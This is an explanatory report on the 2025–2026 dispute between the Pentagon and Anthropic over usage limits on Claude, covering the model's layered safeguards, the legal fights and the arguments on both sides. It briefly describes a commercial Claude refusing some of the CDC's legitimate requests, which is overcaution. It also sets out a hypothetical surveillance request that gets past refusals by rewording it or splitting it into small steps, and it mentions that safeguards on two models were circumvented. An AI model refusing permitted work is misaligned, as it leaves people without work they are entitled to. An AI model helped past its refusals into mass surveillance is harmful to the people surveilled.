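# Disputes between defense buyers and AI suppliers over limits on use

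## How suppliers limit military use of AI, and what a buyer can do about it

Military and intelligence agencies buy much of their artificial intelligence from commercial companies. Since at least 2024, their purchases have included large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Suppliers normally restrict the use of these models through a usage policy, the contract terms that list what customers may not do, and through technical limits built into the product. If a military buyer finds some of these restrictions unacceptable, the two sides have to settle who decides what the model may be used for.

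The largest dispute of this kind began in late 2025 between the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War) and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-uses clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on using Claude to kill without human oversight. The Pentagon then barred the company from its systems.

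In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The four companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for work ranging from logistics to warfighting, according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit and described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

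### How a model reaches a military user

An agency can obtain a model by three routes, and one deployment may combine them. The simplest is a contract with the developer. The July 2025 agreement was Anthropic's first direct one with the Pentagon's AI office, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its two lawsuits over the exclusion. A direct deal can also put a model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform for unclassified work. Talks about adding Claude to that platform grew into the wider dispute.

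Defense buyers can also get an AI model through a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government and may build another firm's model into its product. Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified networks through partnerships like this. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news story from November 2024, describes the best-known partnership, in which agencies would use Claude inside the software of Palantir, a data analytics firm, with hosting by Amazon's cloud business.

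Amazon's part in that deal is an example of the remaining route, the government cloud. A cloud company runs servers that meet the government's security standards, and agencies or their contractors use the model on those servers without the developer having to operate anything.

How a model reaches the military determines who agrees to the usage policy and who controls the computers the model runs on. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone may use it in operations. The firms that agreed to Anthropic's policy for this work were the Pentagon's platform partners. An agreement about what Claude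 may do could therefore be between Anthropic and a contractor, even though the person using Claude worked for neither.

### Three layers of limit

The same order contains the clearest public account of Anthropic's limits. The court described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude.

Suppliers can limit use first through training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result the model declines certain requests. This limit is part of the model, so it remains in place wherever the model is deployed. Training makes refusal more likely but does not guarantee it. Models produce their answers by sampling from a probability distribution, as Anthropic's complaint explains, so the same request can get different responses.

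Anthropic also runs safeguards around its commercial model that are separate from the model itself. They detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, but they protect against misuse only where someone operates them and acts on what they find.

The last layer is the usage policy, in which users agree not to use Claude for certain purposes. This agreement is as enforceable as any other contract.

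Anthropic makes a separate version of Claude for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used through partner platforms since March 2025. It keeps parts of all three layers, in weaker form. Anthropic still trains the model, but trains it to refuse less, because an intelligence agency can't use a model that refuses to work with classified documents or analyze threats. The real-time safeguard is reduced to a monitor that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot stop or change what the model does. The usage policy is looser than the commercial one, but it has always contained the two prohibitions.

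The court called that policy "a purely contractual limit" for Pentagon work, because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic also could not tighten the limits remotely after deployment. A deployed model is static, so changing its behavior means training a replacement and handing it over for testing. The government had argued that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models, but it had backed away from that claim by August.

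A supplier's limits on its commercial products can also block government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The agency's work was legitimate, but Anthropic had set that version's limits with the general public in mind. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

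### One request, followed through

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has phone location data, bought from a data broker, for two million people in American cities. The analyst asks Claude to match the phones to names, note who attended which protest, and rank everyone for further attention. This is mass surveillance of Americans on any ordinary reading, and the usage policy forbids it.

Suppose the analyst works for a private firm with a commercial account. The model's training inclines it to refuse the request, and it may well do so, though a rewording might get past it. If the model starts to comply, the safeguards may flag the exchange while it is still going on and may cut it short. The firm has also broken its contract, and Anthropic has some chance of finding out because its safeguards are designed to detect this kind of use.

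If the same analyst works with the same file on a classified network running Claude Gov, the model might still refuse. But its policy allows the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which looks much like this task with different names in the file. A model that does the permitted work every day has little basis for telling the two apart, particularly if the analyst breaks the task into small steps. If the model complies, the analyst gets the answer whatever score the monitor records, and Anthropic will never see that score. The usage policy still forbids this use, but Anthropic cannot see the prompt and will learn of the breach only if somebody tells it.

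On the classified network, use is limited by the model's trained tendency to refuse and the buyer's willingness to keep its word. An all-lawful-uses clause removes the buyer's promise wherever the law permits the use. That promise matters even if nobody can police it, because agencies have lawyers and mostly try to keep to their contracts. This is presumably why the Pentagon wanted the terms removed and did not simply ignore them.

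### The buyer's tools, from mildest to strongest

A buyer that dislikes a supplier's limits can start by negotiating, which had already worked for the Pentagon before the dispute. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, and the company says it worked with the Pentagon on such changes.

If talks fail, the buyer can switch suppliers, but the strength of that threat depends on whether there are alternatives. At the start of 2026, Claude was reportedly the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later called relying on one model a mistake. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved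 to other suppliers by September, with the Palantir work done months earlier. So replacing a deeply embedded model took the Pentagon more than half a year. This only partly shows how a buyer changes suppliers by choice, because the Pentagon had by then formally excluded Anthropic and its offices had to switch whether or not they liked the alternatives.

A large buyer can also write one standard clause for every supplier, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did in a January 2026 memorandum that ordered "any lawful use" wording into all the Pentagon's AI contracts. This puts the buyer in a stronger position than bargaining case by case, because no official can quietly exempt a favored company, and a supplier that refuses the clause loses the whole department's business when it might otherwise have lost only one contract.

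A buyer can go further than buying elsewhere by formally excluding a supplier. Under a supply chain risk designation, an agency finds that a supplier endangers national security and bars it from sensitive systems. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with different tests, and the court results so far differ. The California court struck down one designation in August 2026, while a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike a decision to buy elsewhere, a designation also affects other companies' purchases. A prime contractor that is happy with Claude and Anthropic's terms must still remove Claude from the covered work.

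### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The government's strongest tool is to order a company to supply it, rather than turn the company away. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct private companies to provide goods and services for national defense. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it on Anthropic if the company did not accept all lawful uses of its AI.

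The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes the parts of the Defense Production Act, which differ greatly in how much power they give the government. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III funds loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of critical goods. Title VII contains general provisions, including an information-gathering power that the Biden administration used to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Hegseth's threat almost certainly concerned Title I.

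Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed Hegseth's threat the day after Hegseth made it. His article, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), distinguishes two powers in Title I of the act. The first lets the government buy the same product as everyone else and get it first. Agencies use this power regularly, and nobody in the dispute objected to it. The second lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used the second power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested it.

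Whether that second power would apply to Anthropic depends on what the government ordered, and the two likely orders correspond to two of the layers above. The government might demand the existing model without the usage policy. It could argue that it wants the same Claude on different terms, and the act's wording about conditions is very broad. Anthropic could answer that it sells Claude to nobody without a usage policy, so the government is asking for a product that does not exist. The regulations partly support Anthropic, since they let a firm reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the question was close, with the breadth of the statute arguably favoring the government.

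The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing. That looks much more like ordering a new product, which the act does not clearly authorize. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant such authority, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the act. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem if courts treated model training as expression.

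Nobody has had to answer these questions, because the Pentagon chose to exclude the supplier instead. The power to compel companies may also have changed since, because most of the Defense Production Act's authorities were due to expire on September 30, 2026. On October 8, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), but that does not show that the power to compel companies also continued.

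### Purchasing power and sovereign power

These tools differ in strength and in the kind of power they rely on. Purchasing power is a buyer's ability to change a supplier's conduct by giving, withholding or attaching conditions to business. Any large customer has some. A bank that disliked Anthropic's usage policy could negotiate, switch to a competitor, or impose the same terms on all its software suppliers. Sovereign power is legal authority that only a state holds. The bank could not force other firms to remove Claude from their products by declaring Anthropic a danger to the nation, or order Anthropic to serve it under threat of criminal penalties.

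By that test, negotiation, buying elsewhere and the standard clause are uses of purchasing power, and the Defense Production Act is a use of sovereign power. Exclusion is harder to classify. An agency that declines to buy from a company, even for a bad reason, is acting mostly as a customer, and the California court noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to pick its AI vendor. The designation adds an official finding of danger and a bar on subcontracting. In his announcement of February 27, 2026, Hegseth went well beyond both, and beyond what any customer can do by spending its money differently. He told every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unconnected to defense.

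Commercial bargaining is also hard to distinguish from coercion when the buyer can punish the supplier as well as decline to buy. Anthropic was negotiating with a buyer that had threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or commandeer its product. Rozenshtein observed that Hegseth did not need to win in court, so long as the threat was credible enough to change behavior. If a supplier drops a restriction under such a threat, the signed contract won't show whether it wanted the sale or feared the penalty.

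## The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over Claude for about five months before Hegseth made his threats in February 2026, and they kept negotiating for several days after he announced the punishment. Anthropic's two lawsuits have since made much of this history public. The fullest account is in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Many of them come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, and Lin treated them as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them.

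### A complaint about surveillance, then a new demand

The first reported conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration was over surveillance work, not weapons. In September 2025, news outlets reported that Anthropic's usage policy had caused friction over such work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which are law enforcement agencies outside the Pentagon. The court's statement of facts doesn't mention the episode, so press reports are the only source for it.

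Relations got worse that autumn for other reasons. In October David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal.

At about the same time, the Pentagon made its own demand during the talks about GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause that would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. The court places the demand in the fall of 2025, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeals court, gives the month as September.

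This was a reversal. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's version had always come with the two prohibitions. While those terms applied, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which a company needs in order to support classified projects. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, the Pentagon did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude. The court found no discussion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk before Hegseth raised the possibility in February 2026.

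Neither side disputes that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and insisted only on the two prohibitions. The months of argument that followed were therefore about those two uses and who had the right to prohibit them.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

Amodei and Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The emails became public on June 30 in a 346-page court filing. They are the best evidence of what each side wanted, because both men wrote them before the two sides were arguing a case in court.

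The two sides also held a negotiating meeting on December 4, and they disagree about what Anthropic said there. Michael later accused the company of demanding an approval role in military operations. Explaining the accusation in a sworn declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at the meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic says it never asked for any approval role. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and it took Michael to be describing Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions.

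Both versions may describe the same conversation. A supplier that offers to consider exceptions is making a concession, since it could refuse them. But an officer who urgently needed an exception would still have to phone a software company and ask for it, so it is understandable that the Pentagon disliked the arrangement.

The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). Meanwhile, Hegseth settled the central question for the whole department in his AI strategy memorandum, dated January 9, 2026, which required "any lawful use" terms. The requirement came in a subsection on "responsible AI," where he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism."

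Five days later, Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped they were closer to engaging with Anthropic's "revised POV." By then he had little room to compromise, because any deal that kept the two prohibitions would have departed from the secretary's written order.

Amodei replied on January 15 with a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. Across the emails, he said Anthropic wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare because Claude could not conduct it reliably and a mistake could be grave. He described surveillance as mainly a problem with the law, because AI makes it possible to learn things about Americans that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. He also warned that Claude might collect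 more information about Americans than the user intended.

Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*, reported from the filing that Michael called Amodei's position "just not workable." Michael offered "one more chance" to agree on core principles, which lawyers could then turn into contract terms. He also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, saying that none existed in the Pentagon's world. Amodei objected that an all-lawful-uses clause would not settle the surveillance question, because American law permits some domestic surveillance. In another email Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use.

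By this point the two men were arguing about different things. Amodei kept describing particular uses and why Claude was unsuited to them. Michael objected to a supplier having a list of restricted uses at all, and he could have objected even if he never intended to use Claude for anything on it. On February 15, after another meeting, Amodei wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language." Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of the email. The drafting was probably a smaller problem than the disagreement over having a list at all. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

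Judge Lin described the private talks as respectful throughout. Reporters who read the same emails called them tense and uneasy, which is also fair.

### The argument becomes public

Both sides were making their case in public by January. Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Newspapers described the negotiations, relying on unnamed sources familiar with the talks. In February they reported that the military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela.

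Amodei and Michael each complained about this coverage in their emails. Amodei was also displeased by public statements from senior administration officials, and Michael later accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. The court's findings do not identify who was talking to reporters.

### The meeting of February 24

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on February 24. The main account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended, and the government has not disputed it.

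According to Heck, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might immediately designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

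These threats imply opposite judgments about Anthropic, because the government excludes a supplier when relying on it is dangerous and compels one when it cannot do without the product. Judge Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic might sabotage its systems. The threats were compatible as bargaining tactics, since either would have hurt Anthropic and the company could avoid both by signing.

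### The last two days

In a public post on February 26, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called the Pentagon's request to Anthropic "simple" and "common-sense" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. The post appears in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026).

Amodei published Anthropic's answer the same day. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors. But he wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted, because AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and could not yet do some tasks safely.

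The negotiators were still exchanging drafts. Amodei told Michael on February 26 that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines." *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by Friday morning Anthropic had turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, which was probably the proposal with this wording.

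According to one press account, which appears to come from Anthropic's side, the talks continued into Friday afternoon. In this version, the Pentagon agreed to remove some wording that worried the company but still wanted to use Claude to analyze data collected in bulk from Americans, which could include their web searches, movements and credit card purchases. Anthropic's leaders refused, and the deal collapsed. If this is accurate, the last obstacle was surveillance, and the two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than their public statements suggested. The court's findings neither confirm nor contradict this account.

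### The directives of February 27

At 3:47 that afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In a post on Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that had tried to force the military to obey its terms of service. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Anthropic's products would have six months to phase them out. Trump wrote that if the company was unhelpful during that period, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

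In a post a little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of arrogance and betrayal and said its real aim was "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

The wording and timing of these posts are undisputed, but the parties disagree about the motive. The government says it acted because the company's conduct in negotiations made it an untrustworthy supplier of sensitive software. Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking publicly, and points out that the posts came a day after Amodei's statement. That day was also the Pentagon's deadline, so the timing alone fits either explanation.

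The dispute concerned two military uses, but agencies with no part in it began to comply that evening. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for the government, withdrew Anthropic's models from its AI service for federal workers. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." In the following week, the Treasury stopped using the models, Homeland Security officials ordered firewalls to block staff access, and the agency that manages the nuclear weapons stockpile told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's AI. Housing regulators and the Department of Veterans Affairs had also lost access by then.

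OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei attacked that deal in a memo to his staff, which *The Information*, a technology news site, published on March 4. The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The designation came a day before the memo was published, and the court saw no sign that officials had known of the memo earlier.

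### The designation and the "very close" email

The Pentagon wrote down its reasons for the designation after Hegseth had announced it. Michael completed a four-page memorandum on March 2, three days after the posts. He wrote that the risk from the company had grown during the negotiations from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat.

He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when it asked for an approval role in operations. He also cited Anthropic's hostility in the press and said its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though the existing terms allowed that use. Both sides agree that Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, but Anthropic denies asking for an approval role. Michael later said the questioning was a comment that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name,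 made to a software vendor. He did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to it.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received a letter the next day invoking both laws that the two lawsuits would test. The company did not see Michael's memorandum until after it sued.

The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, because the designation applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The appeals court quoted his remark in an April order excerpted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Contractors who read both the designation and the post in early March had good reason to be confused, because Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings still stood.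 The California court temporarily blocked that ban on March 26.

Michael sent Amodei a message on the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination. He thanked Amodei for a quick new draft, said he had gone through it with the Pentagon's lawyers, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He said he hoped the attached wording would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received notice of the determination later that day.

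Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum from two days earlier, in which he called the company a hostile party. She concluded that the government was negotiating a contract in private while punishing Anthropic in public. Michael may also have been trying to finish a deal before the letter went out, which would explain his hurry. Under either reading, he was still prepared to buy from a company he had just described as an unacceptable threat.

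The talks seem to have ended about then. Gizmodo's *Dario Amodei Is Reportedly Taking One More Stab at Making Nice* relayed a *Financial Times* report, based on anonymous sources, that Amodei was trying again for an agreement. Amodei said in a blog post that the two sides had spent several days in productive conversations about either a deal that kept the two prohibitions or an orderly exit. Michael then announced that there was "no active" negotiation, as Fortune (2026) reported on March 6. The two statements do not strictly conflict, since Amodei was describing the previous days and Michael the present. But Michael's denial gave no sign of how close he had thought the two sides were on Wednesday.

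### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in a memorandum to the department's leadership. The court record dates the memorandum March 5, though some accounts date it March 6. The order gave offices 180 days to take the products off all Pentagon systems and networks, and it applied the same prohibition to defense contractors. Counting from March 5, the deadline was September 1.

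The military was then using Claude in the war with Iran, which had begun just after the break with Anthropic. AI was helping American forces identify possible targets quickly, Fortune (2026) reported on March 7. Michael had meanwhile turned to other suppliers, and said on a podcast, "I want all of them." OpenAI had reached its agreement, xAI was joining the classified work, and the Pentagon was trying to bring Google's models onto classified systems too.

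The removal went ahead despite the California court's March 26 injunction. The injunction suspended the directives and one of the two designations, but the other designation remained in force, and the Pentagon was still free to change suppliers by ordinary means.

The transition also ran late. When Michael gave reporters his 90% estimate on September 10, he expected the rest of the classified work to move by the end of the month. He said the change had "been great" and that users of Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

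These judgments come from Michael, who led the negotiations, and Vincent reported them without any test results to support them. Michael also held stock in xAI, as Dellinger noted in July. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less positive about the Pentagon's tools. The official paid for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents on GenAI.mil, so the comparison is a poor guide to which model is better.

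In early October, about seven months after the removal order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, including in Maven.

### Mythos and the later talks

The government began discussing a different Anthropic model with the company while the Pentagon was still removing Claude. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would release Mythos, a new model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access.

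Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic described the conversation as productive and constructive. News reports around the same time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so if the reports were right, one part of the department was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was carrying out an order to remove them all.

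The government gave the California court no evidence to explain why it would seek this kind of help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that the Mythos work was defensive and involved neither of the two prohibited uses, so agencies could use the model without resolving the dispute over all lawful uses. That explanation does little to support the claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software.

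Relations improved unevenly after April. In June the administration placed export controls on two newly released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick reported on the technology blog Techdirt that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government to the problem. That quarrel was over by June 30, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. It concerned the models' security and was not directly connected to the Pentagon's contract terms.

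By September, parts of the administration were speaking warmly of Anthropic again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company was back in the president's favor, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). But a week later the Pentagon's Michael stressed that the remaining designation still applied, and on September 25 the Washington appeals court upheld it.

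On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, and neither side had announced a settlement or a return to talks over Claude.

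## The buyer's case that government should decide all lawful uses

Pentagon officials argue that the government, not the supplier, should decide how the military lawfully uses AI, and they have mostly avoided defending mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Around the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, a senior defense official told CNN that the dispute was not specifically about either, and that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user," according to International Business Times UK's *Why Pete Hegseth Is Demanding Anthropic Remove Its AI Safety Limits*. The Department of War (2026) had already made that position a purchasing rule in Hegseth's January memorandum, directing the military to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

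Officials tend to make four arguments for this rule without distinguishing between them. Each rests on a different assumption, and some are much stronger than others.

### Who answers for the use of force

In his February 27 post, Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made the same argument in court. After the California ruling, its senior fellow Joel Thayer repeated in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the terms of war should be set by "those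 most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations."

If the military uses AI in a strike that kills the wrong people, Congress can question the defense secretary and cut the budget, and voters can vote the president's party out. The public has no such power over Amodei. This would be a problem even if his two prohibitions were wise, because the next company's might not be. A supplier with factories in China could forbid the use of its model in defending Taiwan, and people who admire Anthropic's limits would probably not want that company to make the final decision.

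Some critics of the AI companies share this worry. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a scholarly paper, objects to letting the use of AI to identify bombing targets depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO." But the paper calls for keeping such questions open to public deliberation, and a clause drafted by Pentagon lawyers allows little of that either.

The accountability argument depends on officials answering for their decisions. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon interprets the law and applies it to its own conduct, often in secret, and voters can't hold officials accountable for uses they never hear about. A defender of the clause can reply that the same is true of every weapon the military owns, and that the remedy is better oversight by Congress and the courts, which no company's contract can replace.

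That is a good reply, and it shows that companies are the wrong bodies to write rules for the military. But Hegseth also needs to show that the existing rules are adequate and that a company has to take part in everything they allow.

### Knowing in advance that a tool will work

Michael traces his alarm to the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael describing his reaction on a podcast: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such fight? He raised this concern with Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one supplier.

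Michael told the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software if it disliked how the military had used it. Anthropic called this false and said it had raised only routine technical matters with its partners.

The argument doesn't depend on Michael's account of that conversation. A commander who builds a plan around a tool needs to know what it will do, and may reasonably prefer a weaker tool that always runs. Thayer argues that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a version of this argument in September, saying that a dispute over whether the prohibitions covered an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended."

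This argument justifies an all-lawful-uses clause only if the contract terms are an important source of the uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty has other causes, since a model may refuse a request because of its training, or get the answer wrong, whatever the contract permits. Hegseth added to the uncertainty in his own memorandum by asking for new models within 30 days of their public release, which gives officers little time to learn how each one behaves. The Department of War openly accepted that tradeoff, stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

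The best answer is that military engineers can run thousands of prompts through Claude before a mission and count the refusals, but they have no similar way to find out how Anthropic's executives will interpret the words "mass surveillance" six months later. This difference is real, but it matters only as far as the supplier can act on its interpretation, and the two courts took very different views of whether Anthropic could.

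### One set of terms for a whole force

Michael read the existing contracts when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do." By his account, one of them barred the use of Claude to plan missile or bomb attacks. He said the contract would have suited an insurance company better.

A blogger who writes as CDR Salamander recognized the problem from a tour at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul. Each country that sent troops to Afghanistan attached "national caveats," or restrictions on what its troops could do, and the blogger's job included planning around them. According to *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a district might have 2,500 soldiers on paper but only 100 whose government allowed them to fight.

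Michael's stronger reason for uniform terms is backup. Ma reported that Michael told the podcast he wanted several suppliers on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy." If one model fails during an operation, its replacement has to be available for the same task, and a model with a different list of forbidden uses may not be.

This argument assumes that soldiers would have to keep track of differences between suppliers in daily use. That was much less true by February 2026 than it had been in August, because Anthropic had agreed to drop nearly everything in those 25 pages. The two remaining prohibitions were far easier to teach than the original 25 pages.

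The Pentagon could also have made its terms uniform without removing all limits, by writing the two prohibitions into every supplier's contract. Every model would then have been an equally good backup for the others.

Michael could answer that other suppliers would soon ask for more prohibitions. To keep its terms uniform, the Pentagon would have to accept every supplier's bans, so the most cautious company would set the rules for all of them. The law is the only list of limits that already applies to everyone in the force. That answer justifies a firm policy against adding suppliers' bans one at a time, but it doesn't rule out a common standard somewhat stricter than the law, as long as the government writes it.

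### Exceptions and the veto

Hegseth told Amodei at their February meeting that he would not let any company object to individual use cases, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The charge that suppliers hold a "veto" is strongest when they can object case by case. A supplier with a fixed list of bans makes its decision before any fighting starts, but one that can also grant exceptions keeps deciding afterward, because it can refuse an urgent request as well as approve it.

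Michael illustrates this with a missile attack. In the version he gave Pirate Wires, hypersonic missiles are approaching, the military has 90 seconds to act, and no human can respond in time. He said Anthropic's negotiators conceded that this might deserve an exception but told him to "just call me" whenever he needed one. Anthropic has called this "patently false." Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. He told the story again in August and gave the time as two minutes, according to the podcast transcript that CDR Salamander published.

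Whether or not the exchange happened that way, requiring permission for a use has the same effect as refusing it if permission takes longer than the emergency lasts.

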